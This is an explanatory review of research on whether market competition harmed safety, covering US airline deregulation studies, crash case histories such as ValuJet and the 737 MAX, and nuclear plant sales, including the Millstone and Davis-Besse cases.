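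Researchers usually estimate the effect of competition on safety by comparison with the earlier trend. Rose, and separately Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, fitted a trend to several decades of accident or fatality rates and tested whether it changed after 1978. Neither test found a change. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) repeated both tests with data up to 1996 and also found no change.

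He then fitted a trend to 1960–78 alone, extended it to 1996 and compared it with what happened. Deaths per passenger-mile followed the trend until a run of five severe crashes between 1994 and 1996, but accidents per departure levelled off around 1980 and were far above the trend by 1996. The average journey had lengthened from 825 to 990 miles, which helps to explain how deaths per mile could keep falling while accidents per departure did not.

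The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about the trend. Accidents per departure fell by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% a year in the 1970s. To keep up the pace of the 1970s, airlines would have had to halve their accident rate every eight years. The earlier gains came from the one-time introduction of jet aircraft and modern air traffic control. Savage notes that in 1996 the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were still the backbone of the domestic fleet, and that air traffic control technology had not changed for sixteen years.

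Savage thinks it is a stretch to say that deregulation caused the standstill by leaving airlines in a price war unable to afford new aircraft. Fuel became cheaper after 1980, which would have justified keeping older jets under any system, and he doubts that the government's failed attempts to modernise air traffic control would have gone better if it had still set fares. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* also attributes much of the long decline to technology and reports the lowest fatal accident rate for the newest generation of aircraft, though Airbus sells them. Savage's explanation seems likelier, but a trend line cannot prove it.

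### Did airlines cut maintenance?

Mark Kennet most directly tested the fear that competition would lead airlines to neglect maintenance, in a 1993 study. According to Rose, who reviewed an earlier draft, Kennet collected the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may have serviced engines more often than necessary when they could not compete on price, or they may have learned to do the work more efficiently.

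The sample is small and engine shutdowns are uncommon, so he could have missed a modest rise in risk. A broader study by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn points the same way. They sorted the accidents of 1971–85 by the event that began each one. Between the regulated and deregulated years, the accident rate of the established airlines fell by 54%, and the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had been cutting back on repairs, equipment failure should have started a larger share of accidents. But newer aircraft need less maintenance, which may explain part of the fall in equipment-failure accidents.

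However, half of the pilots in a 1986 survey by their union said deregulation had greatly affected safety. One in ten said airlines often pressed them to fly aircraft with more equipment out of order than the rules allow, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. The union had an interest in the answer, but Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money between 1980 and 1985 were more likely to believe deregulation had harmed safety, and much more likely to complain about training and maintenance. A general dislike of deregulation would not explain that difference between airlines.

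Savage suggests that the complaints are compatible with the good accident record because cuts may take years to cause crashes. An airline in decline still has the experienced staff, new aircraft and stocks of parts it paid for in better years. He also thinks the country was "lucky" to avoid major crashes at airlines about to fail. Rose found accident rates slightly above trend from 1987 to 1990, which would fit a delayed effect, but she warns that four years are too few to distinguish such an effect from chance.

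Two other indirect measures show no harm. McKenzie cites an estimate by Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston that airlines' insurance premiums were 22% lower than they would have been without deregulation. Insurers lose money if they misjudge risk, so the estimate deserves some weight, although Moses and Savage point out that premiums mostly reflect the record of the whole industry. *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* (Savage 2004) compared injuries to airline workers between 1973 and 2001 with those in manufacturing and found no effect of deregulation. Only about one in 25 of those injuries comes from a crash, so the finding is more relevant to work such as baggage handling than to the safety of flying.

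### Were new airlines more dangerous?

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) made the strongest case that deregulation caused deaths. They calculated the chance that a passenger would die on a randomly chosen domestic jet flight. By Rose's account, this risk fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, it was 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that had existed before deregulation and 1 in 870,000 on nineteen newly founded jet airlines. Barnett and Higgins concluded that deregulation had made the average flight about 60% riskier than it would otherwise have been.

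Their figures imply that the new airlines operated about 5% of flights and accounted for about 40% of the risk. That 40% comes entirely from three fatal crashes, each at a different airline. If crashes are random, independent events, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the observed rate to three times as high. Even a fifth would be about 1 in 4 million, still well above the risk at the established airlines, so bad luck probably does not explain the whole gap, though it could easily explain a good part of it.

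McKenzie objects to the comparison because Barnett and Higgins assume that deregulation did nothing for the older airlines' safety, but most of the growth in traffic went to those airlines, and experience seems to prevent accidents. He adds that the government was already loosening its controls before 1978, so some new airlines would have appeared anyway. Both points are fair and would reduce the 60%, but they don't explain why the new airlines had a much worse record than the old ones.

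Studies that count all accidents, fatal or not, mostly found no such gap between new and established airlines. Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85 and could not show that the new ones were less safe. If anything, the new ones spent relatively more on maintenance. William Evans found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents as comparable established ones, and suggested that regulators watched the new ones more closely. Oster and Zorn found the two groups alike on five of six measures, but the newer airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for the established ones. The newer airlines also had nearly four times the rate of accidents caused by pilot error, which suggests inexperience.

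The airlines that entered in the early 1990s look worse. Savage found that they had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures between 1991 and 1995, against 5.05 at established airlines. They also had more near-collisions, although their pilots broke flying rules less often. Government auditors found more incidents and more enforcement actions at jet airlines with less than five years' experience. Savage calls his analysis quick, and it does not adjust for routes or aircraft.

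The answer can depend on which airlines count as new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as new because it had flown only within Texas before deregulation, but they counted Pacific Southwest as established even though it had flown only within California. By the 1990s Southwest was so large that Savage counted it as established too. Moving successful newcomers into the established group makes later newcomers look worse by comparison.

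### Small aircraft and overstretched inspectors

Deregulation also allowed the large airlines to drop unprofitable routes to small cities. Commuter airlines took over these routes with smaller aircraft, mostly propeller planes. According to Moses and Savage, commuter airlines had 1.27 deaths per million boardings from 1979 to 1985, against 0.38 on large jets. The rate was 0.67 for the 20 largest commuter airlines, which usually replaced the jets, and 4.08 for the smallest.

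The change was less harmful than these rates suggest, because the old jet services often stopped on the way and most of the danger is in takeoff and landing. Oster and Zorn studied 60 routes and found that average stops per trip fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Rose puts the resulting risk for a whole trip at 0.60 deaths per million on the old jets and 0.87 on the large commuters. Savage puts the remaining gap at about 20% by the mid-1990s.

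Commuter flying grew after deregulation, yet its safety improved faster than that of the rest of the industry. In 1978 the FAA set stricter rules for commuter pilots, training and maintenance, and the death rate per passenger more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Growing traffic led the airlines to buy larger, turbine-powered aircraft at the same time, so the effects of the rules and the new aircraft are hard to separate. Rose notes that one group of commuter airlines, those in the Allegheny system, matched the jets' safety record during the 1970s, which suggests that care and money mattered as well as the type of aircraft.

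The FAA kept up less well with the growth. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, and about 4,000 small operators needed new certificates under the stricter rules, but its staff kept shrinking until 1984. Inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5, and the FAA admitted that it had mostly skipped routine inspections while it dealt with certificates.

Moses and Savage separate the effects of competition from those of government failure. After deregulation, airlines could choose to provide less safety, which some passengers might accept in exchange for lower fares. The government could also fail to add the inspectors and airport capacity that a larger industry needs, which benefits nobody. Moses and Savage found stronger evidence of the second problem, and they observe that governments that favor deregulation often want to restrain public spending too. Official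 reports partly blamed poor FAA supervision for a 1982 crash in Washington and several commuter crashes in 1985. Yet the overall accident rate was not unusual in those years, and Moses and Savage doubt that anyone will ever know how close the country came to a worse record.

### Travellers drawn from the roads

Lower fares also persuaded some people to fly instead of drive. In the late 1980s, cars killed 12.8 people per billion passenger-miles and airlines 0.27, so even a small shift would save more lives than were lost because of the airlines' own problems. Researchers disagree widely about the size of the shift. McKenzie and John Warner estimated that deregulation cut car travel by nearly 4% and saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose finds this implausible because it would mean that former drivers made up most of the growth in air travel.

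Bylow and Savage modelled travel between cities from 1965 to 1988 and estimated that deregulation lowered fares by 8.6% and cut driving by 2.2%. After allowing for typical airline passengers being safer drivers than average, they estimated that the reduction in driving saved 200 to 300 lives a year. McKenzie's more cautious calculation, which uses the FAA's assumption that only 5% of new air travel replaces driving, gives 27.

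Savage adds up the effects for an ordinary year in the 1990s.

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 | 145,000 flights a year at an accident rate 50% above normal |
| Airlines recently in bankruptcy | +2.5 | 960,000 flights a year at an accident rate 14.8% above normal |
| Commuter aircraft in place of jets | +5.2 to +8 | Difference in deaths per passenger since 1980 |
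| Less driving | −205 to −307 | Bylow and Savage's model |
| Total | −193 to −298 | |

Savage says his aviation figures are crude. He takes the 14.8% from Rose's average for all airlines, although she found no link between profits and accidents at the largest ones, so his figure for bankrupt airlines may be too high. He also leaves out any improvement at established airlines. But his estimate of 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air is lower than even the lowest estimate of lives saved on the road. The road deaths show that cheaper flights saved lives, but not whether airlines took as much care as before.

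### Are airlines with fewer rivals safer?

The studies above compare the years before and after 1978, new airlines with old ones, or large aircraft with small. None compares airlines that face many rivals with airlines that face few. The closest to a direct test is Stamolampros's result on market concentration, which was inconclusive. He followed a single industry over time, so anything else that changed in the same months could have affected the result.

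Researchers have speculated that mergers could make flying either safer or more dangerous. McKenzie quotes an early suggestion by Rose that deregulation may have made airlines more efficient and therefore slightly safer, and that the mergers of the 1980s would strengthen this effect. Savage mentions that a newly merged airline may instead cut safety spending to show shareholders that the merger has delivered the promised savings. Neither tested the idea.

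Economists have better data on late flights and lost baggage than on safety, but the evidence that airlines with better service are safer is mixed. Dawna Rhoades and Blaise Waguespack found no correlation between service complaints and safety problems at nine major American airlines from 1991 to 1997, though they found one at 21 regional airlines. A study showing that competition makes large airlines more punctual would therefore be weak evidence about how often they crash.

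### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Savage's model of competition shows how little a passenger might pay for a safer airline. A passenger choosing between two otherwise identical airlines should pick the safer one if

value placed on avoiding a crash > extra fare ÷ difference in risk

In an invented example, the chance of dying is 1 in 10 million on one airline and 1 in 5 million on another, and the safer one costs $5 more. The difference in risk is 1 in 10 million, so only a passenger who valued avoiding a fatal crash at more than $50m would pay the extra $5. At $4m, which Savage places near the top of the range economists used in the 1990s, the safer airline is worth 40 cents more.

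People fear plane crashes more than the odds justify. In one survey that Savage cites, commercial flying had the highest "dread" score of 30 common risks. That fear might make passengers willing to pay far more than 40 cents, but they would still have to know which airline was safer. An airline that advertised its safety record would remind customers that planes crash, which could put them off flying altogether. Airlines instead hint at their safety, for example by praising their mechanics' experience.

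Savage does not think that poor information has driven every airline down to the lowest level of safety, since passengers still avoid the notorious ones. But statisticians cannot distinguish the safety records of large airlines in the same region, though crashes are so rare that real differences could go undetected. The differences between groups of countries are large enough to detect. Barnett estimated the death risk per flight in 2000–07 at 1 in 14 million in long-industrialised countries, 1 in 2 million in newly industrialised ones and 1 in 800,000 in the rest of the developing world. On long-haul routes where airlines from different groups compete, passengers can choose between safer and riskier ones.

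### How investors and passengers respond to crashes

In their 1988 study, Borenstein and Zimmerman also compared passengers' reactions to crashes before and after deregulation. They found virtually no fall in bookings after crashes between 1960 and 1977, so the loss of 10% to 15% of a month's traffic mentioned earlier appeared only after deregulation. Passengers may have become more willing to switch airlines once airlines competed for them, which would mean that competition strengthened the penalty for a crash. However, the estimate for the period after deregulation is imprecise.

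A study in Taiwan found a larger effect. After a crash, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for about two and a half months, and its rivals lost about 5%. If a crash frightens people away from flying in general, rivals have little to gain from it, and each airline has some reason to care about the others' safety.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared crashes that involved pilot error with those where the airline was not at fault. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares lost about 2.3% over two days, or $31m in 1990 dollars. They estimated that higher insurance premiums would account for about $10m of that. The loss was about half as large when the airline was not to blame, as one would expect if investors were judging the airline's conduct. Rose notes, however, that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same loss in both groups.

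Passengers can also avoid a type of aircraft after a crash, but not for long. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989, one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft during the first two weeks. By eight weeks after the crash, DC-10 bookings were within 10% of normal.

Rose warns against reading too much into small market reactions to crashes. Passengers know that no airline is perfectly safe, so they may learn nothing new from a single crash and have no reason to react. These studies would find the same small reactions whether the market had no penalty for carelessness or a penalty severe enough to prevent it.

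### ValuJet, Colgan and the 737 MAX

Three well-known failures show how commercial pressure can be present in a case without investigators finding that it caused the crash.

ValuJet was a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993 and quickly became profitable. In May 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB found that a maintenance contractor had improperly packed and labelled old oxygen generators, which started a fire in the cargo hold. It blamed the contractor, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractors, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold.

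The NTSB did not list competition or cost-cutting as a cause. ValuJet kept its costs low partly by contracting out maintenance, so a connection is plausible, but the official finding was about supervision. Reports of other maintenance problems led to the suspension of ValuJet's flights and the departure of senior FAA officials. Savage notes that the FAA, which had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, then lost the duty to promote it. Rose's estimate of the link between profits and accidents would not have identified ValuJet as a risk.

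In February 2009 a turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 49 people on board and one on the ground. Continental Airlines sold the tickets, but a regional airline, Colgan Air, employed the pilots and operated the flight. The NTSB concluded that the captain responded wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. It also criticised the crew's discipline and Colgan's procedures for choosing a safe speed in icy conditions.

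The investigators thought that tiredness had probably impaired both pilots, but they could not tell how much. They did not include tiredness, low pay or Continental's decision to outsource the flight among the causes. Congress nevertheless acted on those concerns in 2010, requiring airline pilots to have far more flying experience and ticket sellers to name the airline that would operate each flight. The second rule deals with the problem in Savage's model, since passengers cannot choose a safer airline if they don't know which one they are flying with.

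Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. Two 737 MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's investigators blamed Boeing's design assumptions and the reliance on a single sensor, along with maintenance faults and the crew's handling of the emergency. They did not trace these failures to commercial pressure in their report.

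In 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid costly simulator training for pilots. They also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. An international panel of regulators had already reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

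Boeing's customers are airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do and should be harder to mislead, but their knowledge gave them little protection when Boeing did not tell them how the software worked. The committee drew on Boeing's internal documents, so its evidence of competitive pressure is more direct than anything in the statistical studies of airlines. But the pressure came from a single large rival, and one case can't show whether Boeing would have been more careful with no competitor or with several.

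## Did nuclear plants become less safe when sold into competitive markets?

Congress deregulated every airline in 1978, so researchers have mostly had to compare the years before and after. Electricity market reform changed the ownership of only about half of American reactors, so researchers can use the rest to estimate roughly what would have happened without it. The sold reactors produced about 10% more electricity under their new owners. The main safety study found that their safety also improved, but a replication found a much smaller improvement that depended on two years of data. Neither study found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

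### Half the reactors change hands

For its first four decades, the US nuclear industry was run by regulated utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2011). These reactors became merchant plants, which sell their power at market prices. Some buyers also built up large fleets, and the three biggest companies came to control about a third of US nuclear capacity.

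A sale changed how a reactor earned money, but the reactor and its safety regulator, the NRC, stayed the same. Before the NRC transfers a licence, it checks that the buyer can afford to run the plant, according to *Nuclear Power* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That check probably kept out the financially weakest buyers.

The sales mainly test whether safety suffers when a plant's owner depends on market revenue. When a reactor entered the market, its owner gave up a regulated income and gained the right to keep whatever the plant earned. The sales are a poor test of rivalry between companies. An airline can win passengers from another airline by cutting fares, but reactors hardly compete with one another in this way, because they cost so little to run that the grid uses them before most other plants, whatever their owners do.

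### Which reactors did the utilities sell?

Utilities and state politicians did not choose which reactors to sell at random, so the sold and unsold reactors may have differed from the start. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, used data on 126 American reactors to predict which ones utilities would sell. Reactors that belonged to government-owned utilities had about one-fourteenth the odds of being sold that privately owned reactors had. Reactors that took twice as long to build as others had about 2.7 times the odds of being sold. Sales were also more likely in states with liberal policies.

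Benson argues that reform was politically attractive because delays and budget overruns had raised the amount utilities could charge their customers, making electricity expensive. Moving to market prices would shift the cost of past mistakes from customers to shareholders.

A reactor's reliability before 1996, when a federal order prepared the way for reform, did not predict whether the utility would sell it. If utilities had sold their worst plants, or buyers had picked the best, reliability should have differed between the reactors that were sold and those that were kept. But the estimate is imprecise, and a reactor that was ten percentage points more reliable than another could have had anywhere from about half to nearly twice the other's odds of being sold. Reliability is also only a rough guide to safety.

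### More electricity from the same reactors

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in the published version of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reforms were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance. According to Benson, they used monthly data on American reactors from 1970 to 2009 and daily data from 1999. They compared each reactor with its own past and controlled for anything that affected all reactors in the same month, so the 10% excludes improvements shared by all plants over those decades.

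They value the extra electricity at $2.5bn a year. Benson reports that higher operating and capital costs offset about 14% of that. Because the electricity replaced power from fossil fuels, it avoided about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Picker reports that the gains were similar across reactors of different types, manufacturers and ages (*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2011 summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research). Karney repeated the analysis and also found a substantial rise in output (*Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, 2019).

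Most of the gain came from less time out of service. Davis and Wolfram credited both fewer and shorter outages in their 2011 working paper, but stressed shorter ones in the published version. The difference matters for safety because a reactor that stops less often is probably having fewer faults, while one that restarts sooner may have either a better-organised maintenance crew or an owner who is doing less maintenance. Output figures don't show which.

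Davis and Wolfram attribute the gain to deregulation and consolidation together. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one plant to the others, so larger fleets could have raised output even without market prices. Fleet size alone may not be enough, though. Researchers in the early 1990s thought French reactors were more reliable than American ones because a single national company ran them all and used standard designs. But in 2009–18, according to Benson's figures, French reactors were available for 75% of their maximum output and American ones for 91%.

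### What a lost day costs

A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a day's sales are worth

1,000 MW × 24 hours × $60 = $1.44m

Because fuel is cheap, nearly all of that is lost profit when the reactor stops. The $60 price is realistic for the period. Hausman puts the extra generation after the plants were sold at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so Davis and Wolfram's $2.5bn works out at about six cents per kilowatt-hour, or $60 per megawatt-hour. Spread over roughly 50 reactors, it is about $50m each, or 35 days of a reactor's electricity sales. Picker puts the profit from one more hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000, twice the figure here, which would fit a plant with two such reactors.

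A merchant owner loses sales when its plant stops, so it has a strong reason to prevent faults. Suppose that replacing a worn pump costs $0.6m and removes a 10% chance of an unplanned eight-day shutdown, which would cost $11.5m in lost sales. The new pump saves $1.15m on average, so it is worth buying. A regulated utility that can pass both costs on to its customers has little reason to care which one it pays.

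But the same daily loss also discourages caution. If operators stop the reactor for two days to investigate an odd reading, the owner loses $2.88m, perhaps to find nothing wrong. A year-long shutdown ordered by the NRC, however, would cost $526m in sales. Removing even a 1% chance of one is worth $5.3m, more than the two-day stop costs. Without a regulator willing to keep a reactor closed, the owner might make more money by ignoring the reading. When prices fall to $30, all these sums halve, including the sales lost in an NRC shutdown.

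### Hausman's comparison

Output figures cannot show the net effect of these incentives on safety, so Hausman (2014) examined safety directly in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. She used difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others. The table illustrates this method with invented numbers.

| Unplanned shutdowns per reactor per year | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
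|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactors | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reactors that utilities kept | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.3 |

Only 0.3 of the sold reactors' 0.9 fall can be due to the sale, because the other reactors improved by 0.6 over the same years. That shared improvement came from changes across the whole industry, such as better equipment and the industry's own inspections through INPO. The sold reactors started with a worse record in this example, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because the method compares changes. The estimate would be wrong if the sold reactors had already been improving faster than the rest.

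Half of the sales had taken place by 2001. Hausman allowed for national trends and for differences in the reactors' technology and size. She also plotted unsafe events at the sold reactors, relative to the others, against the time before and after each sale. Such a plot can help reveal a difference in trends that began long before the sale, or a rise in unsafe events just before it. A rise might happen if an owner about to sell neglected the plant, and the later recovery would make the new owner look better than it was.

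She found reductions after the sales in all four of her measures: initiating events, fires, escalated NRC enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. She describes the individual estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are infrequent, but says the results held up when she changed the details of the analysis.

A rough calculation shows how noisy such estimates can be. If events are random and independent, the standard error of a proportional difference-in-differences estimate is about

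√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of events in each group before and after the sales. With 400 events in each of the four cells, the standard error is 10%, so a true fall of less than about 20% could easily pass for no change. With only 40 in each cell, as might be the case for fires, the number of events would have to drop by nearly half before researchers could be confident that the sale had any effect. A modest increase in fires would be just as hard to detect.

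Hausman found fewer events at reactors that were running more, and the extra output strengthens her result. A stopped reactor cannot have an emergency shutdown, so reactors that run for longer should have more of them. If a reactor runs 10% more hours with the same number of events, its rate per hour falls by about 9%.

Each measure could also improve for reasons unrelated to the danger of a serious accident. Initiating events could fall because operators hesitate to stop a reactor that is making money. Enforcement actions depend on what inspectors look for as well as on what owners do. Staff receive much of their radiation dose during outages, when they open up and repair equipment, so shorter outages alone could reduce it. A drop in fires is harder to explain in these ways, but fires are rare. All four measures moved in the same direction, which makes it less likely that any one of these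 explanations accounts for the whole result, although shorter outages and reluctance to stop a reactor could both come from a desire to keep selling power.

### A smaller effect on a second look

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of initiating events after correcting several problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller and less significant effect of the sales. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis.

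Having two fewer years of data should not, on its own, make much difference to a result's significance. Suppose the sales all took place at the start of 2002 and the data ran to the end of 2009, with 400 events in each cell of the calculation above. Dropping the last two years would remove a quarter of the events after the sales and raise the standard error from 10% to about 11%, which would matter only if the result had been borderline. So either it was borderline, or the sold reactors did unusually well compared with the others in 2008 and 2009.

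The two good years could have been luck, or the new owners could have needed several years to improve their plants, in which case the early data would understate the benefit. The gap should have closed after 2009 if it was luck and persisted if the plants had improved.

Hausman (2019) responded in a two-page *Comment* in the same journal to the issues Lei and Tsai had raised. The replication is still a good reason not to rely on any particular estimate of the improvement in initiating events. It did not cover fires, enforcement actions or radiation doses, but those results cannot make up for the weaker evidence on initiating events, because fires and enforcement actions are rarer and radiation doses depend on the length of outages.

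The evidence against a large deterioration in safety is stronger. Hausman's estimates suggest an improvement, and Lei and Tsai's corrections make it smaller but don't reverse it. The reactors also ran for more hours, which should have led to more events if the owners had let them deteriorate. But an estimate that is not significantly different from zero is also compatible with a small deterioration, and none of the studies measures the risk of a meltdown.

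### Reactors in other countries

If market revenue alone made owners run reactors better, other countries that opened their electricity markets should have seen similar gains. Benson tested this with data that reactor owners and governments supply to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He measured reliability rather than safety. The two overlap most in unplanned losses, the output a plant fails to produce because of problems such as broken equipment. The table gives his averages for 2009–18.

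| Country | Reform of the electricity market | Output available, % of maximum | Unplanned losses, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Early | 92.1 | 1.7 |
| United States | Sale of about half the reactors | 90.8 | 1.9 |
| Spain | Early | 86.4 | 3.0 |
| South Korea | Began, then stalled | 80.8 | 1.5 |
| France | Late and limited | 75.4 | 8.9 |
| United Kingdom | Early | 74.6 | 13.3 |

Unplanned losses do not vary consistently with market reform. South Korea had the lowest in the table under a state-owned company, and Britain, one of the first countries to reform, had the highest. British reactors are mostly of a gas-cooled type that few other countries have built, so their problems may be due more to the design than to the market.

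Benson therefore also compared reactors with their own earlier records, using 552 reactors and nearly 180,000 monthly observations. In the United States and Canada, the availability of privately owned reactors rose by about seven percentage points when an owner separate from the local utility took over. Elsewhere he found modest gains or none. In four European countries that reformed early, availability fell by about 15 points at state-owned reactors that entered a competitive market while still part of a utility, although those countries had only 69 reactors in total.

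In North America, separation from the utility raised availability by almost as much where there was no competitive wholesale market (6.5 points) as where there was one (7.4). This suggests that the gain came mostly from letting owners keep the money they made by running plants better, as Benson hypothesized. In Ontario, for example, the state-owned power company leased eight reactors in 2001 to Bruce Power, a partnership of private companies, unions and a pension fund. Bruce Power sells its electricity at a long-term contract price, which shields it from market swings, but it keeps what it gains from producing more or spending less. It has also paid for costly refurbishments to restart idle reactors.

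Benson's paper is a preliminary draft, and an unfinished analysis in it raises a doubt about the American results. Politicians and utilities chose which reactors to reform, so he tried to isolate the part of reform that came from outside pressures, such as state politics and European Union rules. His early results showed smaller effects, possibly none, but he had little confidence that he had coded the analysis correctly. He also did not test whether the reformed reactors were already following a different trend before the reforms.

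### Merchant plants since the sales

Hausman warned that her result might not hold under a weaker safety regulator. American oversight is unusually close, with NRC inspectors working full time at every plant. The agency is now streamlining its work under recent executive orders and the ADVANCE Act. Hausman's evidence predates these reforms, which could remove paperwork that does nothing for safety, or could weaken the threat of closure that gives owners a financial reason to be careful.

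The NRC's ratings would be slow to show a difference between merchant and regulated plants. The NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025, which leaves little variation to study. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the agency, notes that the category does not depend on how many minor violations a plant has. Grand Gulf had 27 such violations in 2024 and was in the same top category as plants with far fewer.

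Hausman's other main warning, that her result may not hold for plants close to shutting down, has become more relevant. Of the 13 American reactors that have closed since 2013, GAO counts eight in competitive markets, four in regulated ones and one in a market that mixes the two. In August 2025, 30 of the 94 remaining reactors were in competitive markets and 55 in regulated ones. If no reactor has switched between market types since 2013, about a fifth of those in competitive markets have closed, compared with about 7% of those in regulated markets.

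Between 2016 and 2021, state subsidies and other measures helped keep open 20 reactors whose owners had said they would close them or seemed likely to, according to congressional researchers cited by GAO. Technology companies have since agreed to buy power from some plants for 20 years, which gives the plants' owners a steadier income than the market does.

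## Do nuclear owners cut safety when money is short?

Hausman found an average improvement after the plant sales, but a few owners could still have let their reactors deteriorate, and one such owner could be enough to cause a disaster. Two American cases show how this deterioration can happen. Northeast Utilities cut costs at its Millstone plant in Connecticut until the NRC kept it closed in 1996. FirstEnergy ran its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. Both companies were solvent, so these cases are better evidence about cost targets than about a shortage of money. There is little evidence on nuclear owners in real financial trouble.

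### Northeast Utilities and Millstone

An NRC study of plant spending found that nuclear plants cost much more to run in the 1970s and 1980s than the industry and its regulators had expected. Northeast Utilities, which supplied electricity in southern New England, responded in the mid-1980s by trying to become the lowest-cost producer, a strategy then fashionable among management consultants. MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* describes how managers kept to this strategy for a decade despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public. The managers met much of their cost target, but they also took on a growing risk that the NRC would declare the company's three large reactors at Millstone unsafe.

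Most of the savings that affected safety came from leaving work undone. The GAO concluded in 1998 that managers, expecting competition, had put off maintenance and let the backlog of known faults grow.

In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, realised that the oldest reactor's crews were moving all of its fuel into a storage pool much sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. The shortcut saved about two weeks at each refuelling, according to a 1996 cover story in *Time* magazine. The company was paying about $500,000 a day for replacement power, so it saved about $7m each time. Galatis spent two years pressing his managers before he went to the NRC, which by *Time*'s account had known about the practice for years. The NRC had already fined the company in 1993 for harassing another engineer who raised safety concerns.

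The oldest reactor was closed for refuelling when the story appeared, and the other two stopped in early 1996. The NRC then required a vote of its commissioners before any of them could restart. It also ordered the company to hire outsiders to oversee how it treated employees who reported problems. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. Repairs cost several hundred million dollars, and the company eventually sold the plant.

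MacAvoy and Rosenthal report in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* that earnings, the share price and executives' pay all improved under this strategy in the ten years before the shutdown. They argue that the managers had good reason to ignore the risk, because a long shutdown would hurt shareholders, customers and the public far more than it would hurt the managers. The board could have stopped the managers on the shareholders' behalf but did not.

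This explanation rests on the history of one company, and nobody can directly observe what its managers were thinking. They may have believed the reactors were safe enough. But staff and regulators had warned them for years, so they almost certainly knew the NRC might act.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If water leaks through a crack and evaporates, it leaves acid that can corrode ordinary steel. The cracks that matter most are in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry the control rods through the reactor's lid.

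In 2001 operators at another plant found nozzles that had cracked partly around their circumference. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water could escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then compromised on a shutdown in mid-February.

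In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor's lid found a hole the size of a football beside it. Acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only the lid's stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, to hold back the water.

The damage had been developing for years, so postponing the inspection did not cause it, but the delay meant the reactor ran for six more weeks with a hole in its lid. FirstEnergy had missed better chances to prevent the damage. During the 2000 refuelling, staff saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid and left some of them in place. For about a decade, the company had also put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to clean and inspect.

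The reactor stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600m in repairs and replacement power. The NRC fined the company $5.45m in 2005, the largest penalty the agency had imposed until then. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28m to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about its earlier inspections. Juries later convicted two people who had worked at the plant.

In its own 2002 analysis, FirstEnergy blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that the rules required. An NRC task force found that the company, the industry and the agency itself had failed to learn from earlier leaks. The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that it had let the reactor run past December largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said that staff had made a judgement about safety.

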